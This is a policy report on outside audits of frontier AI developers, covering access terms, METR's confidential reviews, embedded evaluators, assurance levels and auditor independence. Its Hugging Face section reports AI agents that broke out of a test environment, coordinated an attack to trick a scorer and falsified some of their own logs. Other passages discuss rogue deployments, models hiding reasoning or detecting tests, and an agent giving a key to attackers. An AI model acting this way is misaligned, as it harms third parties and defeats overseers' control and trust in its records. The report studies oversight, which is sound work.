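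| "Safety training removed the dangerous knowledge." | Permission to fine-tune the model | Most of the training data |
| "We did not train on pirated books." | A search of the training data, and records of where it came from | Weights and architecture |

A developer can reasonably refuse to reveal its model's internals for a fairness audit, as long as it lets the auditor run enough queries. The same refusal would be much harder to defend if the audit were testing the claim that nobody can get round the model's safeguards. An auditor who asks for the training data to measure fairness should have to explain why queries would not be enough.

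An auditor who needs the weights can test them indirectly on the developer's computers without copying them, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. A developer could also invite auditors to work in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Either arrangement needs careful design because, according to Casper and colleagues, some combinations of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct the model, although a small subset of the weights would be unlikely to help a thief.

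These arrangements protect the developer's secrets better than the auditor's, because the developer can watch the tests. Bucknall and colleagues criticize several proposals for secure audits on this ground, including one that requires the developer to read and approve all of the auditor's code. They suggest that a neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each only what it needs to know, though both would have to trust it.

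Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three standard levels, which could save the parties from negotiating every audit from scratch:

- **AL1** combines black-box access with minimal information about the model. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- **AL2** adds some internals, such as the probabilities of each word, and more detailed information, such as the share of the training data that deals with dangerous subjects. It might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
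- **AL3** provides white-box access and comprehensive information. It might suit a model whose release depends on the result of the audit.

The access levels depend mainly on how risky the model is, but the experiments suggest that the claim being checked matters at least as much. An auditor may need only queries to measure the fairness of a very capable model, but cannot check a weak model's training data with black-box access.

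Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a separate term of the agreement. In three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. An auditor with white-box access for three days might achieve less than one with black-box access for two months. Casper and colleagues point out that the code and settings for fine-tuning a large model may take weeks or months to get right, so a developer that shares its own could make a short audit far more useful.

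An auditor that can only query a model cannot tell whether the answers are genuine, so it might combine two kinds of access. It could send thousands of ordinary queries to measure fairness, then ask to see the model's internals for a hundred of them, chosen at random after the developer has recorded all the answers and internals. The developer would reveal much less than in a full white-box audit, but would risk being caught if it had altered many answers. Nobody has shown that this works for a large language model, and the detector in the manipulation experiment was far from reliable.

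One drawback of negotiating claim by claim is that the auditor must know what to look for, and the teams in the auditing game did not. An auditor checking whether anything is seriously wrong with a model cannot say in advance which secrets it will need. If the developer grants access only for specific claims, it will mostly learn about faults that somebody already suspected. An auditor doing this kind of search has a stronger case for broad access from the start, including to the training data.

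## What have outside reviewers achieved under confidentiality terms?

Several AI developers have let outsiders examine confidential material in return for some control over what the outsiders publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, wrote most of the published reviews. It takes no payment from the companies it reviews, but it accepts free use of their models for this work. Since 2025 it has reviewed confidential evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, under terms that have varied considerably.

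### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full text, the redacted version it planned to publish, a critique by one of its teams and samples from its tests. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR (2025) agreed that the risk was low.

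METR had also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure is a concern because a model penalized for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but Anthropic might not have corrected it if nobody outside had asked.

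Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, including whether the stated reasons were sound and whether anything removed was relevant to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small and covered details of training methods, data filtering, internal research and the differences between model generations. METR thought the redactions were justified on balance, because the details could plausibly help competitors and publishing them would have done little for safety.

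METR asked for a public summary of how Anthropic had ruled out large differences in ability between certain models, a redacted topic that mattered to METR's conclusion. Anthropic added a statement that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in computing power behind Opus 4. METR could not verify that estimate directly, so readers know only that METR saw it.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's, but a single interview is weak evidence.

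A confidentiality agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes to it. Anthropic did use METR's private comments to improve its own report, and the number of significant problems on METR's list fell from six in an earlier draft to three. As a result, the public did not see some of the report's original faults. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews each time, one of the report as first received and one of the revision. It recommends that people read the review of the first version.

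The next review, in March 2026, covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer deciding before release would not have had.

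In May METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, about the risk that AI could automate research and development. The section concluded that the risk was very low, but METR (2026) found that it did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only that evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion, but it accepted it because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and nobody had publicly reported otherwise.

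The redacted material mattered more in METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had said that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

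### Four companies and a redaction statement

Each of those reviews concerned one company's account of itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR asked its own question of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI: could AI agents inside a company start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without any human's knowledge or permission?

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and shared confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

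The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. But the companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, so readers need a way to judge whether the missing material matters.

METR addresses redactions in a "redaction summary statement", a short notice at the top of the report. Because METR has seen the redacted passages, it can say whether they were important without revealing their contents. In this case, it stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text said otherwise. If METR cannot say that, it qualifies the statement, much as an accountant qualifies an opinion on a company's books.

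The statement depends on METR's judgement of what is important. METR acknowledges that companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not qualify the statement because of these removals. A detail that does not affect a conclusion about rogue deployments might still matter to a customer or an investor. The statement also covers only what METR saw and could not publish, so it gives no assurance about evidence that a company never showed to METR.

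Another term let any company withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. Suppose six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left. The public would have seen a report on the other four, with no reason to suspect that others had left. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report therefore does little about the lemons problem, because it doesn't give public credit to developers that manage their agents unusually well or lead customers to leave careless ones.

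METR did not have the same freedom to publish without approval when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account (METR, 2026).

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking problems broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

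Eight days later OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The investigators could answer seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
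- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement ruled out examining whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated itself. It formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from the final week.

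#### Access to the evidence

OpenAI originally offered two days at its offices. The investigators worked from about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily have missed agents that behaved differently, and the investigators pointed out in their drafts that the data was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 records, some of which they already had, selected by whether the agent had used the message board where the agents organised the attack.

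The investigators then tested whether the new collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the record of the agent that had written each one. If a tenth of the relevant activity had been missing, about ten of the messages should have had no match. The investigators concluded that they had records of the vast majority of the activity. OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the records, so this check was better suited to finding a careless omission than a coordinated one.

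The extra time also let the investigators correct mistakes. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, referred to a stage of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

The investigators could not query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the test with different instructions to find out what caused the behaviour. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data from its staff.

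OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public report to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. Another seventy short quotations would have been of little use for distillation, but they might have revealed something about how OpenAI trains its models. Outsiders cannot judge whether they would have without seeing the quotations.

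#### What the inquiry found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers.

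The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records, apparently as small experiments. An auditor of AI agents therefore cannot assume that the agents' logs are accurate, even if the developer hands over everything it has.

OpenAI's own report left out much of this. Forlini reports that OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside report was 91, and that OpenAI left out examples of the agents' messages that its staff had already shown at a security conference. OpenAI's report also omitted the exact prompt the company had given the agents, although the agents' instructions were one of the seven questions in the outside inquiry.

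#### Objections to its terms

Critics thought the inquiry far too small and narrow. Goyal and colleagues describe it as the only external investigation of the breach and cite it as a sign that auditors' authority remains unresolved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

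The most obvious gap was that the investigators could not examine two periods in depth. OpenAI's staff had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards in May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators therefore could not say whether the attack was an isolated case or the worst of many.

Critics also objected to the use of AI in the analysis. The records were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the incident, though Greenblatt (2026), summarising the inquiry, attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. An AI system that tended to excuse other agents' behaviour could have left out something important. The investigators warned that their AI tools' work was often unreliable and hard to check.

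Others questioned whether the inquiry was independent. OpenAI had set the limits, could redact the findings and had provided about $400,000 worth of free computing. It could also decline to invite outsiders after the next incident. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from allowing future inquiries affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

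To its credit, OpenAI tripled the investigators' time on site, let them question nine of its researchers and shared over a thousand unredacted records. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. The public now has detailed evidence about what the agents did, much of which would probably not be public otherwise, but much less about what OpenAI did. For example, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but the investigators had no authority to examine how many signals there were or who had seen them.

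### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators concluded from the Hugging Face incident that outside reviewers should already be working inside a developer when something goes wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the incident, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research had an interest in this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support the argument. The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an audit limited to products on sale would not have covered it.

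In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar pledge, though the two companies announced different arrangements.

Anthropic went first, on 15 October, with an arrangement for six METR staff. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares the arrangement to bank regulation, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's other evaluators have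 less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, the four organisations may consult internal models, source code and training data. Each works on an agreed subject. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

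| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the access | Six people from METR | Staff of four organisations, including six from Apollo Research |
| How long it lasts | Ongoing | Pilots, such as six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |
| What they can examine | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can | Confidential material within an agreed scope |
| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |
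| Control over timing and publication | No veto | The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| What evaluators can say about the limits | METR can say whether it considers a redaction justified | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Under OpenAI's terms, four organisations with different methods may notice things that one would miss, and a company that dislikes one evaluator's findings still has to deal with the other three. But an evaluator limited to an agreed subject cannot easily follow unexpected evidence into another part of the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but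 says the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment.

Anthropic's plan says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR is not meaningfully independent, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the law would not let an accountant with such ties audit a company's books. Anthropic also compares METR to bank examiners but leaves out that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave.

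### What METR could not publish

On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A year earlier, METR had managed only one interview.

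Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions about risk in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the redaction summary, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. It had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment, though three weeks earlier it had announced much narrower categories for redaction. The work began in August, so the older terms may still have applied.

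Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. If the evidence explained how the company had sped up its research, competitors could have copied its methods, and the whole industry might then have moved faster. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Such evidence especially needs a second opinion, and only METR and Anthropic could give one.

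The assessment still revealed something to the public that Anthropic's own report had obscured. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of that report. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it conveyed much more confidence than the private one.

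The difference may have mattered for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators depend on employees to answer questions candidly, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether employees can safely do so. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

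OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

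Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company has to be able to punish an employee who leaks secrets, even to a well-meaning recipient. But if staff do not know exactly what they may tell an evaluator, the cautious ones will say less than the rules allow. This could happen whether or not OpenAI treated the three fairly.

OpenAI's plan for embedded evaluators, published five weeks later, includes a protocol for discussions with employees. The protocol could help if it clearly states what staff may disclose to an evaluator and protects those who follow it. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

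### How much is a reviewer's agreement worth?

In all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR accepted the company's main conclusion that the risk was low. This could be because the risk was low each time, or because METR would have agreed even if it had not been.

A reviewer's endorsement is more reassuring if the reviewer would rarely endorse a false claim. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a company's claim of low risk is true, and that a reviewer endorses 95% of true claims. If the reviewer would also endorse 60% of false claims, because it sees too little or is reluctant to offend, its endorsement should raise your confidence only to about 86%. If it would endorse just 10% of false claims, your confidence should rise to about 97%.

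METR's public criticism of Anthropic suggests that it does not approve companies' claims automatically. It said that one of Anthropic's arguments failed and that the company's monitoring was worse than it looked. But METR also admits to softening some of its work for OpenAI and other companies to preserve its relationships with them. Neither fact shows how often METR would miss a false claim. Measuring that would require giving reviewers cases with a known fault, as researchers did in the auditing games.

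Voluntary access also leaves some companies unreviewed. The *Frontier Risk Report*, for example, has no findings about xAI or DeepSeek. Participating companies can choose when to invite reviewers, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports generally came after the models were in use. Reviews at that stage can correct the record and improve the next report, but they are too late to inform the decision to release the model.

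The terms have improved in some ways. In 2025 Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, and a year later it gave up any veto. The change came after a series of incidents in which AI agents exceeded their instructions, and after a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. Public pressure can evidently lead to better access without a law, but a company could withdraw that access when the pressure eases.

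The arrangement has also not been tested by a major disagreement. METR agreed with Anthropic in October mainly because Anthropic's models were limited in what they could do. As models become more capable, METR will have to rely more on evidence about safeguards and alignment, which it has already called inadequate. If that evidence does not improve, METR may have to reject a company's main conclusion, and the company will then have to decide whether to keep giving METR access.

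## What would make a confidential audit trustworthy?

When an auditor examines secret evidence and publishes only a conclusion, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the developer. That is an improvement if the auditor sees enough to notice a problem, can catch a developer that lies, gains nothing by being lenient and is free to publish bad news. An auditor that meets only some of these conditions may ignore problems because it depends on one large client, or miss them because it sees only what the developer chose to show.

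In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of private auditors under public supervision. They want every audit report to state how much the auditor relied on the developer's unverified claims.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level describes the auditor's confidence, not the developer's safety, so an audit at the highest level could conclude that the developer's safeguards are very poor.

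| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; some model internals, decision records and staff interviews | That the sampled records are typical and the company is not actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
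| AAL-3 (high) | Years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

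Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice because most evaluators at the time had no more access than ordinary customers, and even the best reviews were short and relied heavily on the company's statements. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Such a review would not meet some other industries' standards for an audit.

They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The main obstacles were agreeing on how to protect secrets and standardising the methods, which they thought possible by the middle of 2026. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic that autumn look closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1.

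The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible because the auditor would have to know that nothing important is missing. Someone can switch off a safety feature or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick and leave little trace. Closer monitoring would also expose more of the developer's secrets. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

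### One claim at each level

A developer might claim that its staff never use a new model before it has passed safety tests. Such a claim matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. The auditor and developer would first have to agree on what "new model", "use" and "passed" mean.

At AAL-1, the auditor would read the testing policy, interview a few key staff and examine the records of one model. It might notice that staff began using the model a week before the date on the test report. If it found nothing wrong, it could say only that it saw no sign that staff had used that model early, and the company may have dozens of others. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole.

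An AAL-2 auditor could compare release checklists with usage logs and ask people in several departments what happened, but it would check only a sample. Suppose the company has put 40 models into internal use and skipped the tests for two of them. An auditor that picks 10 models at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two, and picking 20 raises the chance to 76%. But if someone left both models off the list the auditor samples from, a larger sample would not help.

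To find unlisted models, an AAL-3 auditor would use compute accounting, which means tracking what the company's processors did and looking for gaps. Suppose a company has 100,000 processors and its records account for 97% of their time. The missing 3% equals 3,000 processors running continuously, which could run more than 40 copies of a model that needs 64 processors. The method is therefore better at exposing a large secret training run than at exposing a few employees using an untested model. The auditor might still learn about those employees from interviews or internal messages.

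At AAL-4, the processors would produce signed statements of which programs they had run. Several independent teams would make surprise inspections, take apart sample chips to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The auditor could then rule out even a small hidden deployment, unless the company had found a new way to cheat or a flaw in the cryptography behind the signatures. Such a flaw probably seemed unlikely in January 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses that December.

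### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

Proprietary engine-control software helped Volkswagen hide its cheating on emissions tests. Regulators measured emissions in laboratories using a published routine. The software in around 11 million diesel cars worldwide contained code that detected when a car was being tested.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 without seeing the code. They drove cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board, and one emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year before it admitted cheating in September 2015.

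Copyright law had discouraged independent researchers from examining car software. That summer the US Environmental Protection Agency opposed an exemption for them because it feared owners would tamper with their engines. The Librarian of Congress granted the exemption weeks after the scandal broke.

The road test worked because the car could not detect that it was being tested. But the test could not show whether fraud or a fault caused the result. Establishing that required the code or a confession. An AI auditor likewise needs some queries that the developer cannot recognise as tests, and enough inside access to explain any difference they reveal. At AAL-2, the auditor would also compare the statistical "signature" of the model it tested with that of the model customers use.

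An AI model may detect that it is being tested even if its developer is honest, a difficulty that Volkswagen's regulators did not face. In a statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for tests that still work when this happens, supported by secure access for independent third parties.

### Who pays, and who chooses?

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, mainly consulting. Andersen therefore had a second income to protect, and it sometimes audited work it had helped design.

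The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, points out in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as Enron's destroyed Andersen. The risk to their reputation should make auditors careful, but it did not stop Andersen from signing off on Enron's accounts.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and made a committee of the client's board, instead of its managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Clients still pay their auditors, though, and PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly criticised careless work and box-ticking.

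Other fields commonly treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. This safeguard would not have flagged Andersen's work for Enron, which provided less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, but the partners who handled the account had far more at stake than the firm did. In AI, the limit may be too strict, because few companies develop the most advanced models and an auditor whose clients paid equal fees would need at least seven to keep each below 15%.

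Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of these companies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

Brundage and colleagues consider such conditions necessary but insufficient, because the auditor still wants to be hired again. The developer can also approach several auditors and choose a lenient one. If each of five auditors independently has a 30% chance of accepting weak evidence, a developer that approaches all five has an 83% chance of finding at least one that will.

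A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Gujarat, India, where Esther Duflo and other economists ran an experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central pool, and spot-checked their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment mattered.

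Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pay into a shared fund, started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Such a fund would make each auditor less dependent on any one developer, but auditors as a group would still depend on the industry being willing to contribute.

Insurers could also fund audits. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits, at least for losses their policies cover. They have less reason to care about a catastrophe whose cost would far exceed the policy limit. Brundage and colleagues, who have interests of their own here, suggest that insurers deserve particular attention but do not recommend a payment model. Two of the colleagues work for the AI Underwriting Company, which The Decoder lists among the funders of AVERI, Brundage's institute.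 AVERI has also accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies.

### Who controls the report?

The Illinois General Assembly lets the developer decide what to remove from the published audit report. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted original.

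State officials also receive the redacted version. The audit provisions do not clearly entitle the state to an unredacted copy, though legislators evidently thought it might obtain one, because another clause exempts unredacted copies from freedom-of-information requests. If a developer wrongly labelled an embarrassing finding a trade secret, officials might have no unredacted copy to compare with the published text.

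Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and senior executives and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a standard summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. METR's redaction statements already do something similar, but METR has no one to appeal to if a company insists on removing something important. Under the proposal, an arbitrator would settle such disputes until a standards body could take over.

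The arbitrator would need permission to read the disputed passages and enough expertise to judge whether a competitor could use them. It would also need a deadline, because if the passages stayed secret until it ruled, a developer could delay bad news by disputing the passages that contain it.

The proposal lets the developer correct factual errors in a draft, but the developer's objections go on the record. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence. Outsiders would then know that something was missing, which is necessary for Milgrom's argument about silence to apply.

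### Protecting testers and checking auditors

An auditor that publishes bad news risks a lawsuit from a much richer company, particularly if the company's share price falls. Independent researchers can also lose their accounts if their tests break a product's terms of use, as anonymous testing may require.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test in good faith, follow published rules and report what they find responsibly. It would not cover anyone who stole or misused data. Developers could offer much of this protection by contract now, without a new law. A badly drafted safe harbour could leave nobody liable if it excused a careless auditor and the developer then escaped blame by pointing to the audit.

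Auditors also need someone to check their work. The proposal would accredit auditors, with separate qualifications in subjects such as cybersecurity and biological risks, and create an oversight body modelled on the PCAOB. That body could hire a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access and see whether the two reached the same conclusion. It could also fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To limit capture by the people it supervises, many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

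California took a step in this direction in September 2026 by enacting two laws on AI auditing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. OpenAI supported the laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would create its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

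Illinois will require its first audits a year before California's register is due. The Illinois General Assembly tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for the most advanced AI systems. Some evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on results. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows its own expanded version. A voluntary standard helps readers compare evaluators, but evaluators have no licence that could be revoked for breaking it.

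### Can auditors keep secrets?

Developers can reasonably object that an auditor might leak their secrets or be hacked. An auditor with several clients is an especially attractive target, because a thief could obtain secrets from all of them in one place.

In February 2026 METR described how it tries to prevent this. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. Only researchers working on an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise responding to awkward questions. METR warns them that denying they have access to one model can reveal something about another, and that betting on a public prediction market can reveal what they know.

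The next month, attackers stole a METR access key. METR (2026) explained in August that a researcher had put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server, and that a fault in the application had switched off the login check without warning. The attackers asked an AI agent on the server for the key, and the agent gave it to them. Over three weeks, they used about $600,000 in credits for a developer's models. METR did not notice sooner partly because its own tests use so much computing, and partly because the developer had supplied the credits free, with no spending limit.

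The key worked only on public models, and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive, so METR's internal barriers limited the damage. Those barriers were less reliable in May, when hackers who seemed to be after money or access to advanced models probed METR's systems. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models but also held some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the attackers did not find it and that nobody took sensitive data in either incident. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and added monitoring.

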